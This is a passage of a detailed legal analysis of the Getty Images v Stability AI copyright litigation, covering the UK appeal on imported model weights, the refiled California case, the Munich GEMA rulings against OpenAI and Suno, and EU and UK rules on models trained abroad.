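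Lawyers disagreed about how much of the copyright dispute was open on appeal. The law firm Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to address both whether an infringing copy has to be a copy and whether the High Court was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's works. The second question is very unlikely to be open, given Getty's concession at trial. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* says that Getty does not appear to be challenging the High Court's finding, and probably cannot.

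### What Getty has to win

Getty needs the Court of Appeal to agree with it on four points:

1. An article can be intangible. The High Court agreed with Getty.
2. An infringing copy need never have contained a copy of the work. The High Court disagreed.
3. "Making" the weights includes training the model and not just saving the finished file. The High Court disagreed.
4. Training the model in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. The High Court's ruling left this open.

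Stability needs to succeed on only one of these issues. If the Court of Appeal decided that an "infringing copy" need not be a copy of the work, but that "making" the model weights means only saving the file, Getty would still lose, because saving the file doesn't copy any photographs.

Getty would also need to keep the High Court's findings on imports and knowledge.

### Getty's grounds and Stability's answers

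Popple and Acton list Getty's grounds of appeal. In several of them, Getty complains that the judge passed over the clear definition in section 27 and relied on the general meaning of "copy" in section 17. Stability argued at trial that an infringing copy has to be a copy, even if only briefly.

Getty also says that part of the judge's reasoning was circular. She wrote that section 27 is not concerned with a process that may involve infringement but "ultimately produces an article which is not itself an infringing copy". Whether the article is an infringing copy was the question she had to answer, so that sentence cannot support her conclusion. But Getty gains little from this objection, because her argument from section 17 does not depend on that sentence.

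The complaint about "making" is Getty's best argument, but Getty cannot win the appeal on it alone. Getty says the judge ignored the model's development, looked only at its final form and never properly analysed what "making" means.

Getty also says the judge misapplied two earlier cases, *G4S v G4S Trustees* on defined expressions and *Sony v Ball* on the memory chip. Both are High Court decisions, so the Court of Appeal does not have to follow either. Whether or not it agrees with Getty about them, it could reach the judge's conclusion from the wording of the Act or allow the appeal.

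In its last ground, Getty says the judge did not take account of its policy argument that the import rules exist to stop people avoiding UK copyright. Stability replies that widening liability is a matter for Parliament. That reply depends on Stability first winning the argument about the Act's wording. If the wording clearly excludes models that contain no copies, a court cannot use the Act's purpose to rewrite it. But if the wording allows both readings, choosing the wider one is ordinary interpretation.

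Popple and Acton thought the position was "arguable either way". They described the Court of Appeal as fairly friendly to intellectual property owners and willing to make big decisions. They also expected the court to worry about how many other articles Getty's reading could cover.

### The record industry's intervention

The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the appeal. Interveners are not parties to the case, but the court allows them to make arguments because the result may affect them. "Infringing copy" means the same for recordings as for photographs, so the decision will also apply to a music generator trained abroad on British records.

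The BPI argued that the High Court's ruling may let companies train models abroad and then sell them in the UK free of UK copyright rules. This fairly describes the ruling's effect on downloadable models that contain no copies. It is too broad for UK copyright as a whole, because a model that produces a recognisable recording for a British user could still lead to a claim over that output.

The BPI also said that the ruling sets no general rule about memorisation, which is correct because the judge relied on Getty's concession about one family of image models. Even if Getty loses the appeal on the ground that an "infringing copy" must itself be a copy, a record company could still bring a claim over a song that a music model had memorised.

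### Stability's possible challenge on "article"

The record companies' position would be worse if Getty lost because the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling that an article can be intangible. In January 2026 Popple and Acton expected Stability to ask for that reversal. Stability would not need permission for a separate appeal, because a party that won can file a respondent's notice asking the higher court to uphold the result for other reasons.

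Popple and Acton thought it quite possible that the court would agree with Stability, particularly if it was willing to read the 1980s parliamentary debates, which the High Court judge had declined to do. They also thought Parliament may have intended the rules on primary infringement, rather than the import rules, to cover intangible copies. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) that the judge's ruling on intangible articles also appears to depart from principles of EU copyright law.

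Stability would win on either ground, but the two decisions would affect other cases differently. Suppose a music model's weights contain a copy of a British recording, and a company in Sheffield downloads them. If the court decides only that an infringing copy must be a copy, the record company can still use the import rules against the Sheffield company and the developer. If the court decides that an article must be a physical object, those rules do not apply to the download. The record company would then have to argue that saving the weights in Sheffield made a new copy of the recording, which is primary infringement.

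### Whether training in the UK would have infringed

If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy" and "making", a court still has to apply the hypothetical making test. As Slaughter and May point out, the Court of Appeal would have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. It might instead send that question back to the High Court.

Getty has a good argument about Stability's own process, because Stability stored copies of the training images in the cloud, and neither the exception for temporary copies nor the one for non-commercial research seems to apply.

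Other developers could argue that the import rules would not apply to their models even on Getty's reading, because the same training would have been lawful in the UK. A developer might have a licence that covers training in the UK, or have used only works whose copyright has expired. A university might have trained a model solely for non-commercial research.

The answer would also matter to developers in the UK. Slaughter and May noted that it could show how the Court of Appeal views similar questions of primary infringement. Getty abandoned its training claim without a ruling, so the appeal could still produce the first guidance from a senior English court on whether commercial training infringes copyright. The court would be considering hypothetical UK training to decide a case about imports, but a developer who actually trained a model in London would do the same copying.

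### The consequences for developers, platforms and users

In the table below, a win means that Getty succeeds on all four points. A loss means that the court upholds the High Court's reasoning and does not limit the import rules to physical objects. In both cases, the developer is assumed to have trained its model abroad on photographs it had no licence to use.

| Who | If Getty loses | If Getty wins |
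|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer that publishes weights | Not liable under the import rules unless the weights contain a copy of a work | Liable for distributing the weights in the UK if it had the required knowledge |
| Foreign developer with only a hosted service | The import rules do not apply while the weights stay abroad | The import rules still do not apply while the weights stay abroad |
| Platform that distributes weights | Not liable under the import rules unless the weights contain a copy of a work | Could be liable once it has reason to believe the weights are an infringing copy |
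| UK business that keeps weights on its own computers | Can keep them unless they contain a copy of a work | Could be liable for importing or possessing them once it has reason to believe they are an infringing copy |

For Getty and Stability, a Getty win would mostly matter for money and precedent. Stability has retired the versions in the case, so an order to stop distributing them would change little. Getty could seek damages for past downloads. It would also have grounds to reopen the costs order, because that order made it liable for the costs of the import claim, which it would now have won. Getty had to make an interim payment of almost £4.4 million under the order.

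#### Developers that publish weights

Suppose a company in California trains an image model on 50 million unlicensed photographs and publishes the weights. If Getty loses, a British photographer whose work was in the training data cannot use the import rules unless she proves that the weights contain one of her pictures.

If Getty wins, a photographer would only have to prove that the developer copied her photograph during training and that doing so in the UK would have infringed. She would not have to prove that the model memorised anything. The same would be true of every other protected photograph in the training data, so a single file of weights could be an infringing copy of millions of works. This is the biggest practical difference between Getty's argument and one based on memorisation.

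The developer would struggle to deny knowledge, since it chose the training data. It could argue that the law was uncertain before the appeal, but the High Court did not treat Stability's uncertainty about the law as a defence. A Getty win would weaken that argument further.

A court could order the developer to stop distributing the weights in the UK and to pay damages, as CMS noted. The developer could respond by obtaining licences, retraining the model or blocking downloads from UK addresses. It could also keep publishing the weights elsewhere, because UK copyright would not prevent someone in America from downloading them. Blocking would not affect copies that people in the UK had already downloaded.

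#### Developers that only run hosted services

If Getty won the appeal, the import rules would still not cover hosted services, because the model weights stay abroad. The High Court held that using such a service involves no import on any reading of the Act. Popple and Acton expected this to let Stability avoid the rules even if it lost the appeal, unless Getty found a new argument.

If a developer offers the same model both as a download and as a hosted service, a claimant might argue that the weights have already been imported through the downloads, and that charging British customers to use them on a server amounts to hiring them out. The argument looks weak, because the copy on the server has never entered the UK and the customer never receives it.

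A claimant might also argue that the generated pictures are infringing copies. A designer who saves a picture from a foreign service brings a file into the UK, and the picture would not exist without the training. But the service does not need the training photographs to generate it. To treat the picture as an infringing copy of every photograph in the training data, a court would have to count making the model as part of making each picture. That would extend Getty's reading well beyond its own claim that the model's weights were the infringing copy.

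The exemption depends on where the weights are, so a developer could lose it by moving them. If the Californian company rents servers near London to give British customers faster responses, it brings the weights into the UK and keeps them there for its business. On Getty's reading, that could make it liable even if no customer downloads anything. A win for Getty would encourage developers to keep their weights and servers abroad, and British users could still get the same pictures through a browser. Developers that let people run the model themselves would have the most to lose.

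#### Platforms

Slaughter and May explain that Getty alleged Stability had distributed the model through the Hugging Face platform. Getty did not sue the platform, but other copyright owners might if Getty wins. Fairhurst wrote that nobody could then possess, sell, hire, advertise or distribute such models in the course of business in the UK if the training was unauthorised and had no other lawful excuse under UK law. His list covers what platforms do, although he did not discuss the knowledge requirement for secondary infringement.

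The main dispute would be about knowledge. A platform did not train the models it distributes and may carry too many to investigate. In *LA Gear v Hi-Tec Sports* (1992), the English courts held that "reason to believe" requires knowledge of facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe something, not just suspect it, and allows some time to evaluate those facts. A platform that received a detailed letter naming a model, its dataset and particular photographs would struggle to deny knowing such facts. The model's page might also provide some of them, since developers often name their training data there.

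UK regulations from 2002 also protect companies that store files for their users from having to pay damages, if they did not know of the infringement, or of facts that made it apparent, and removed the file quickly once they found out. A court can still order such a company to stop the infringement. Platforms would therefore probably remove models from their UK service after a complaint, or ask developers to confirm how they trained their models.

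If Getty loses, a platform would face these questions only over models that contain copies of works.

#### UK businesses that keep the weights

Suppose a design company in Bristol downloads the Californian model and runs it on its own computers. The company did not train the model and may know nothing about the photographs. If Getty loses, the company can keep the weights unless someone proves they contain a copy of a protected work.

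If Getty wins, a company that downloads a model's weights for business use will have imported them and will possess them in the course of business, so its liability will depend on what it knows. It probably would not be liable for downloading a popular model with no warning signs. But if Getty then sent it evidence about the training, it could become liable just by keeping the file.

Section 99 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows a court to order a business to hand over an infringing copy in its possession. For a file of weights, the practical equivalent would be deleting it. Section 107 also uses the phrase "infringing copy" to define criminal offences, including importing one for business use with the required knowledge. If the Court of Appeal interpreted the phrase widely in Getty's case, it would therefore also widen the criminal law, which is a reason for it to be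 cautious.

The company might also have fine-tuned the model on its own licensed pictures and sold the result. That training would be lawful, but most of the new weights' abilities would still come from the original training in California. Popple and Acton warned that Getty's reading could make third parties liable, and this company would be an obvious example. The Court of Appeal could rule on Stability's own weights without deciding how far the rule extends, so a Getty win could leave British companies that adapt foreign models unsure whether they may sell the adapted versions.

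## Suing over the training under foreign law

Each country's copyright law covers copying within its borders. If a developer copies photographs in Virginia, American copyright law applies rather than section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Moving the training abroad therefore changes which country's law a photographer has to sue under, and often which court she has to sue in.

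The fact that the training took place outside the UK was Getty's weakest point in London, but it could help Getty in the United States. Stability told the High Court that the training took place in the United States, so it would struggle to persuade an American court that the copying happened somewhere else.

### From Delaware to California

Getty sued in the federal court in Delaware on 3 February 2023, less than three weeks after it issued its London claim. Its amended complaint named as defendants the English company Stability AI Ltd and the American company Stability AI, Inc.

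An American court can decide a claim against a company only if it has personal jurisdiction, which requires the company to have enough connection with the place where the court sits. In May 2023, Stability AI's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss or Transfer This Action* argued that the Delaware court lacked personal jurisdiction and that the case could not go ahead without a party Getty was unable to bring before the court. The defendants asked the judge to move the case to the Northern District of California if he did not dismiss it.

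Getty asked for discovery about jurisdiction, meaning documents and answers that might show a sufficient connection to Delaware. In a letter that July, Stability AI objected that Getty had not alleged enough facts to justify a claim against the English company there. But the court granted Getty's request, according to IP/DE (2025), a blog about intellectual property cases in Delaware. The two sides had also agreed to several extensions, and the case made little progress.

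On 14 August 2025, about two months after it gave up the training claim in London, Getty withdrew the Delaware case after two and a half years and filed a new one in the Northern District of California. Stability had proposed that court in May 2023. Thompson's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) records that Stability had admitted it was subject to personal jurisdiction there. The Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025) reports that Getty had previously opposed a move to California.

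Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) named a third Stability company and demanded a jury trial. As Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images refiles lawsuit v. Stability AI in ND California* (2025) pointed out, the complaint also made a new argument about harm, that Stability's use of the photographs had diluted the market for them. On this argument, large numbers of generated pictures can reduce a photographer's sales even if none of them resembles her work.

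### What Getty claims in California

The California case includes the two copyright claims, over training and outputs, that Getty dropped in London. Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs from its websites, with their captions and other data, and many more from its customers' websites. It wants damages and a court order to destroy every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. Both sides set out their positions in Getty Images and Stability AI's *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which they filed two days after the High Court's judgment.

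At this early stage, Stability asked the judge, Trina Thompson, to dismiss all of Getty's claims except the copyright claim. Most of the six it challenged concern Getty's watermarks. On 23 April 2026 she dismissed only one, under a law against providing false copyright information. She accepted that Getty had adequately alleged that Stability knew its models produced distorted Getty watermarks. But Getty also had to allege that Stability intended the watermarks to assist or conceal infringement, and in its complaint Getty seemed to describe them as accidental by-products of training. Thompson gave Getty until 7 May 2026 to amend the claim.

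After the English judgment, Getty said it would be "taking forward findings of fact" into the American case, the journalist Charlotte Tobitt reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (2025). Getty emphasised the finding that Stable Diffusion's developers had used its works for training, wherever the training took place. That finding may add little, because Stability had already accepted in London that some of the training images came from Getty's websites. Stability's agreement not to dispute 17 particular works applied only to the English case.

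The High Court's findings about what Stability knew of its training data and its control over watermarks could be more useful to Getty. But Stability, which in California describes its models as "not a database of copies", can cite Getty's concession in London that the model weights hold no copies of its photographs. The American court will have to decide how far to rely on any of this.

Getty has warned the court that it may need evidence from people in the UK and Germany who helped develop the models. Getty tried to show in London that such people had made copies where they worked. They could be useful witnesses in California even if they never saved a photograph on their own computers, because they could describe what happened on the American servers.

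Under the timetable reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the parties had until 18 September 2026 to gather factual evidence and until 19 October to attempt private mediation. On 13 July 2027, the judge will hear arguments about whether to decide the case without a trial. If the case survives and the parties do not settle, a jury trial will start on 18 January 2028, almost five years after Getty first sued in Delaware.

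### Fair use

Stability's main defence in California is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on its market. Rulings on AI training have so far depended heavily on the facts. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in California accepted the AI company Anthropic's training on books as fair use, but not its creation of a general library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work, according to the law firm McKool Smith. Also in June 2025, another California judge ruled for Meta over the training of its Llama models. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the legal search company ROSS, which had trained its software on 2,243 summaries of points of law from its rival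 Westlaw. It was the first American appeal court to decide whether AI training was fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. ROSS's software only found passages in existing judgments, though, so the result could be different for a generative model.

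Getty can argue that it is in the same position as Westlaw. It says Stability sells a substitute for Getty's photographs and competes with Getty's image generator. Stability can reply that Stable Diffusion produces new pictures, whereas ROSS's software returned text that already existed.

Getty may have lost an advantage by moving its case from Delaware to California. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, where trial judges must follow the ROSS decision. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so Judge Thompson can treat the decision as persuasive but does not have to follow it. The Third Circuit ruled 13 months after Getty moved, so Getty could not have known about the decision at the time.

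### *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth*

In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an English court can hear a claim for infringing a foreign copyright, such as an American one, if it has jurisdiction over the defendant.

Andrew Ainsworth made the Stormtrooper helmets for the first *Star Wars* film. Decades later he sold replicas from England, some to American buyers, and Lucasfilm sued him in London under UK and US copyright law. The UK claim failed because the helmet was not a sculpture, so it did not qualify for the full copyright protection Lucasfilm wanted. The Court of Appeal also rejected the US claim, holding that English courts could not decide such claims.

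The Court of Appeal had relied on an old rule about land. In 1893, in a dispute between two companies over mines in southern Africa, the House of Lords held that English courts could not decide who owned land abroad or award damages for trespassing on it. An Australian court later refused to hear a claim over a patent granted by another Australian state, partly because a patent, like title to land, comes from the government of a particular place. The Court of Appeal thought the same principle covered foreign copyright.

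The Supreme Court disagreed. Parliament had abolished most of the rule about trespass in 1982, and the reasons for what remained made little sense for copyright, which does not normally depend on a grant from a government. A 1995 Act had also replaced a test that blocked claims under US copyright. Under that test, English courts heard a claim about something done abroad only if it would also have been a wrong under English law, and copying in the United States does not infringe UK copyright.

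An English court that hears such a claim applies the law of the country whose protection the claimant seeks, under an EU choice-of-law regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. If a photographer sued in London over copying in Virginia, the judge would apply American copyright law, including fair use, rather than UK copyright law. The Supreme Court also saw no objection in principle to ordering a defendant to stop doing something abroad. It left open how far English courts can decide claims over foreign patents and other rights that depend on a government grant, particularly when the validity of those rights is in dispute.

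### Whether Getty could have used foreign law in London

Stability AI Ltd is an English company, so jurisdiction, which held up the Delaware case, would have been a simple question in London. Getty could in principle have asked the High Court to decide whether the company infringed American copyright by training Stable Diffusion in the United States.

Getty would have had to prove that it held the American copyright in each photograph and that Stability AI Ltd was legally responsible for copying it in the United States, but it would not have needed evidence of a download in the UK. Stability's responsibility might have been difficult to prove for version 1 of Stable Diffusion, because German researchers had done much of the work. If Stability had relied on fair use, both sides would probably have called American lawyers as expert witnesses, since English courts treat the content of foreign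 law as a question of fact.

In the United States, the owner of an American work has to register the copyright before suing. This requirement would probably not have prevented a claim in London, since the UK Supreme Court described it in *Lucasfilm* as purely procedural, because the copyright exists without registration.

A claim under German law would have been much weaker. Stable Diffusion had several connections with Germany, but its researchers had worked remotely on the Amazon cluster. Getty would have needed to prove that somebody for whom Stability was responsible had copied its photographs in Germany, and it could not find proof of such copying in the UK. German law also has an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), which can apply if the owner has not reserved that right.

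Getty could instead have argued that people in Germany copied its photographs whenever they downloaded the weights. But it would then have had to allege that the weights contained the photographs, which it chose not to do.

Getty probably kept American law out of the London case because it had started a separate American case almost immediately. Suing over the same American copying in both countries would have cost more and risked conflicting decisions. An American court also offered a jury, and its judges regularly apply fair use. By June 2025, when the training claim collapsed, it was far too late to add a new claim in London. The month before, the High Court judge had refused to let Getty add even new details to its existing claim.

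Other claimants may find the *Lucasfilm* route more attractive. A British photographer with no case in America could use it to sue an English developer in England, even if the developer trained its model on American servers. Suing a Californian developer with no presence in England would be harder, because she would first have to establish that the English court had jurisdiction over it. In either case, an English judge would have to decide questions about fair use that American courts have not settled.

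### The Munich rulings

GEMA is a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It has won two cases against AI companies in the Munich Regional Court, and memorisation was the deciding issue in both.

The court decided the first, *GEMA v OpenAI*, in November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment. It found that song lyrics from the training data remained in OpenAI's models. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for infringing outputs because OpenAI designs and trains the models, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. GEMA lost its claims about the authors' moral rights. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the ruling was under appeal in August 2026.

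In *GEMA v Suno*, on 31 July 2026, the court went on to consider training done in another country. Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, had trained two versions of its model in the United States on recordings taken from YouTube. GEMA sued over six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but did not describe the melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's generator produced recognisable versions of all six songs. One took 176 identical prompts, another took 124, and the other four took between 4 and 14, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The lyrics in the output proved nothing about the model because the prompts contained them, so the melodies were better evidence.

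The court inferred from the similarities that the model had memorised all six works. Suno's software had divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and discarded some of the detail. The court held that a work stored as probabilities was still a copy, comparing it to an MP3 or a JPEG, which also lose detail. The judges made the musical comparisons themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, which seems an obvious ground for appeal.

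### How the Munich court dealt with training in America

The court considered the model separately from its training. Suno served its German customers from servers in Germany that held the model. Since the court had found that the model contained the songs, each server held a copy in Germany, and German copyright law applied. The German exception for text and data mining did not protect Suno, because keeping a song inside the model goes beyond analysing it. The court also found that Suno had bypassed a technical barrier on YouTube and so lacked the lawful access that the exception requires.

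The court applied American law to the training. It weighed the four fair use factors and decided that they favoured GEMA. Suno had copied complete recordings of highly creative works, and its model could generate songs that would compete with the originals. The court distinguished the rulings for Anthropic and Meta because neither case involved outputs that recognisably copied the claimants' books. It ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach.

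Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to "German copyright liability". The wording could mislead, because the court held Suno liable for the American training under American law and applied German copyright law to the copies in Germany. The decision therefore fits the principle of territoriality, even though a German court ordered an American company to change what it does in America. American courts do not have to accept the Munich judges' view of fair use.

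Most copyright owners, including individual photographers and agencies like Getty, could not bring the same case. Suno argued that the court had no authority to judge its training under US law, according to CMS. The court relied on a special rule in Germany's Collecting Societies Act, which gives organisations such as GEMA a choice of court that others do not have, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. The rule also requires a connection with a German case, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win*. Any copyright owner can use the *Lucasfilm* rule, but the English court must have jurisdiction over the defendant.

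Suno could still appeal the judgment on 3 August 2026, when an English translation began to circulate. GEMA could enforce the orders without waiting for an appeal if it deposited security, which the court set at €150,000 for each of the four main orders.

### Whether the English and German results conflict

The English and Munich courts considered different models, and the claimants made different allegations, although PPC Land described the decisions as "two readings of the same technical question".

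| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged contents of the model | Getty accepted that the weights held no copies of its photographs | GEMA alleged that the model had memorised six works |
| Evidence from outputs | No evidence that a generated picture derived from a Getty photograph | Recognisable versions of all six works |
| Location of the model | Servers abroad, and the computers of people who downloaded it | Servers that included some in Germany |
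| Law applied to training in America | None, because Getty claimed only under UK law | US copyright law |

Because of Getty's concession, the High Court did not have to decide whether a model that can recreate a photograph contains a copy of it. The Munich court decided an equivalent question about songs, but it also said that not all models memorise their training data. Both results could be right on their own facts. The two courts would conflict if a claimant in London proved the same kind of memorisation and the High Court still held that numbers in a model can never be a copy.

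The Suno ruling also shows a risk for hosted services that keep copies of a model near their customers. Suno's users never received the weights, but the company's servers in Germany were enough to bring the model under German copyright law. On the Munich court's view of memorisation, a developer that put a model on servers near London would commit primary infringement in the UK if the model had memorised a protected photograph.

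## Proposals to apply copyright rules to models trained abroad

Each legal route so far has depended on where somebody copied a work, imported a file or stored a model. Lawmakers can avoid relying on those locations by imposing duties on anyone who supplies a model in their country. A developer that wants customers there must then follow the local rules, wherever it trained the model.

Governments already regulate medicines, electronics and cars this way. A manufacturer can build a car in any country but can sell it in the UK only if it meets UK standards. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a market-access approach.

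A rule for models offered in a country can cover hosted services as well as downloads, so it can apply to companies outside the scope of the UK import rules. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyright works. Under a stricter rule, a country could bar a model from its market unless the developer had a licence for every protected work used to train it.

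### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the main existing example. Its copyright duties, which took effect in August 2025, apply to providers that place general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) on the EU market.

Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. The policy must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs. An opt-out for online works must be machine-readable, for example an instruction to web crawlers in a website's files.

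Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. According to the UK government, the template requires details of the types and amount of data, the main public datasets and the web crawlers the provider used. It does not require a list of individual works or the disclosure of trade secrets. A summary for Stable Diffusion would therefore list the LAION dataset but not Getty's photographs. British photographers can read these summaries, even though the UK has no such rule.

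Neither duty makes the provider liable for copyright infringement. Suppose a company in Virginia trains a model on a French photographer's pictures despite her opt-out, then offers the model in France. The AI Office can examine whether the company had a proper policy. But under *Recital 108*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it does not check the training data work by work, and the Act does not change how copyright rules are enforced. The photographer cannot claim damages under Article 53. She would have to sue for copyright infringement, and the company would reply that it did the copying in America.

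Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Alina Trapova, a law lecturer at University College London, told a House of Lords inquiry that she had been "very sceptical" of the code but that AI companies appeared to be following it.

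### How far the EU's policy duty applies to foreign training

Under Recital 106 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered opening paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, providers should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. This is meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

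Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that this passage refers to the copyright policy, not the summary of training content. The passage is hardly needed for the summary, because a provider can describe what it did in Virginia even if EU copyright law does not apply there.

Courts use recitals to interpret EU legislation, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Article 53(1)(c) is binding, but it only requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which is itself territorial. Quintais (2025) identifies this as a conflict between the AI Act and EU copyright law in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

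A provider that trains in Virginia could argue that its policy complies with EU copyright law because that law does not apply to copying there. The Commission could reply that the policy must respect EU opt-outs everywhere, since the recital would otherwise have almost no effect. The provider's reading is closer to the wording of the article, but the Commission's better fits the purpose of the Act.

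If the provider is right, the Act could encourage developers to avoid EU copyright rules by training abroad, the behaviour it was meant to prevent. The legal scholar Adam Buick has argued that a developer could avoid the EU's opt-out rules by collecting no data from servers in the EU and training entirely elsewhere. A competitor that trained in Paris would still have to follow them.

Some members of the European Parliament want to go further. London Freelance's *Lords demand respect for copyright* describes a draft report, due for a vote in March 2026, that called for more transparency and for compensation for past unlawful use of copyright works. Article 53 does not require providers to pay anyone. Such reports can press the Commission to propose legislation, but they do not change the law.

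### The UK consultation and Baroness Kidron's amendments

The British government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. It preferred a new exception that would let developers train on works they could lawfully access unless the owners had opted out. That exception would have covered copying in the UK and imposed no new copyright requirements on models trained abroad.

Another proposal, Option 1, would have required licences for AI training in all cases. It was the first choice of 81% of respondents, while 3% chose the government's preferred exception. Many responses were templates written by campaign groups, so these figures do not measure public opinion.

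The consultation also asked whether the law on models trained abroad needed clarifying, but made no specific proposal. The Publishers' Association answered that supplying such a model in the UK already infringed copyright if the developer had trained it on protected works. The High Court has since rejected that view for models that contain no copies of the works. Other copyright owners asked for a change in the law, and many preferred regulation like the EU's to amending copyright law. The IP Federation, which represents companies on intellectual property, opposed both options and said the UK should instead make itself a better place to develop AI.

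Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill while the consultation was open. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed amendments to strengthen copyright law on AI and make developers disclose which works they had used. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries signed a letter supporting the amendments. A group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI".

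The UK government later described amendments to the Bill as attempts to extend UK copyright law and transparency rules to models trained overseas. One amendment would have made the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, responsible for enforcement. None of these amendments became law.

The resulting *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* required the government to publish more research instead. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* explains that section 135 called for an economic impact assessment of each option in the consultation, and section 136 for a report. Both were due by 18 March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* notes that the report had to consider AI systems developed outside the UK. The government did not have to change the law in response to either document.

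### What Option 1 would have required

The consultation was vague about the treatment of foreign models, so the UK government had to make assumptions to assess it. The government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assumes that Option 1 would apply UK copyright law to the training of any model available in the UK. The developer of a foreign model would need the same licences as if it had trained the model in the UK, and would have to publish details of its training data.

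The government identified two ways to apply copyright rules to models trained abroad. Parliament could amend the copyright rules on imported infringing copies, which would let photographers sue under them. It could instead pass a separate market-access law, which would probably need a regulator with the power to demand information and punish companies that did not comply.

Option 1 would go further than a Getty win in the Court of Appeal, as the table shows.

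| | Import rules if Getty wins | EU AI Act | Option 1 (not adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the rule | Importing the weights or dealing in them in the UK | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Making a model available in the UK |
| Hosted service with weights kept abroad | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| What the developer needs | Training that UK copyright law would have allowed | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Training that UK copyright law would have allowed, and published details of the training data |
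| Who enforces it | Copyright owners | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Copyright owners, a regulator or both |

### The Lords committee and the government's decision

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) less than two weeks before the government's deadline. The committee concluded that UK transparency rules should in principle apply to every model on the UK market, wherever the developer trained it, and that the rules should have statutory force for large developers.

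The committee was more cautious about copyright itself, acknowledging that it is territorial and can regulate training done entirely overseas only to a limited extent. It suggested that the government use its purchasing power, for example by considering compliance with transparency rules when it buys AI systems. It did not recommend making foreign developers obtain UK licences for overseas training. It also warned against rules that would encourage British developers to move their training abroad or foreign ones to withhold new models.

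Asokan thought the report's most significant contribution might be its treatment of this enforcement problem (*House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*). The committee wanted developers to license the works they use, but a disclosure rule would not oblige a company in Virginia to buy a licence. It would only give British copyright owners more information about what the company had used.

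On 18 March 2026 the government dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out. It also proposed not to amend copyright law "at this time" for systems developed outside the UK. It decided against creating a regulator for AI and copyright or giving the job to an existing one, and said it would work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data.

The government said it wanted to wait partly so that the courts could clarify the existing law in the Getty appeal. Waiting makes sense for downloadable weights. But the appeal cannot settle whether the UK should regulate services hosted abroad, which fall outside the import rules, and the Court of Appeal cannot create a duty to disclose training data, so ministers will face much the same choice on those questions after the judgment.

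The government's position has changed little since. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in training. In its response in August 2026, the government repeated that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee responsible for culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask when that review would appear. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she said the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take. She was also unclear which minister was in charge of the subject after a reorganisation of departments.

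### The case for rules that apply wherever training took place

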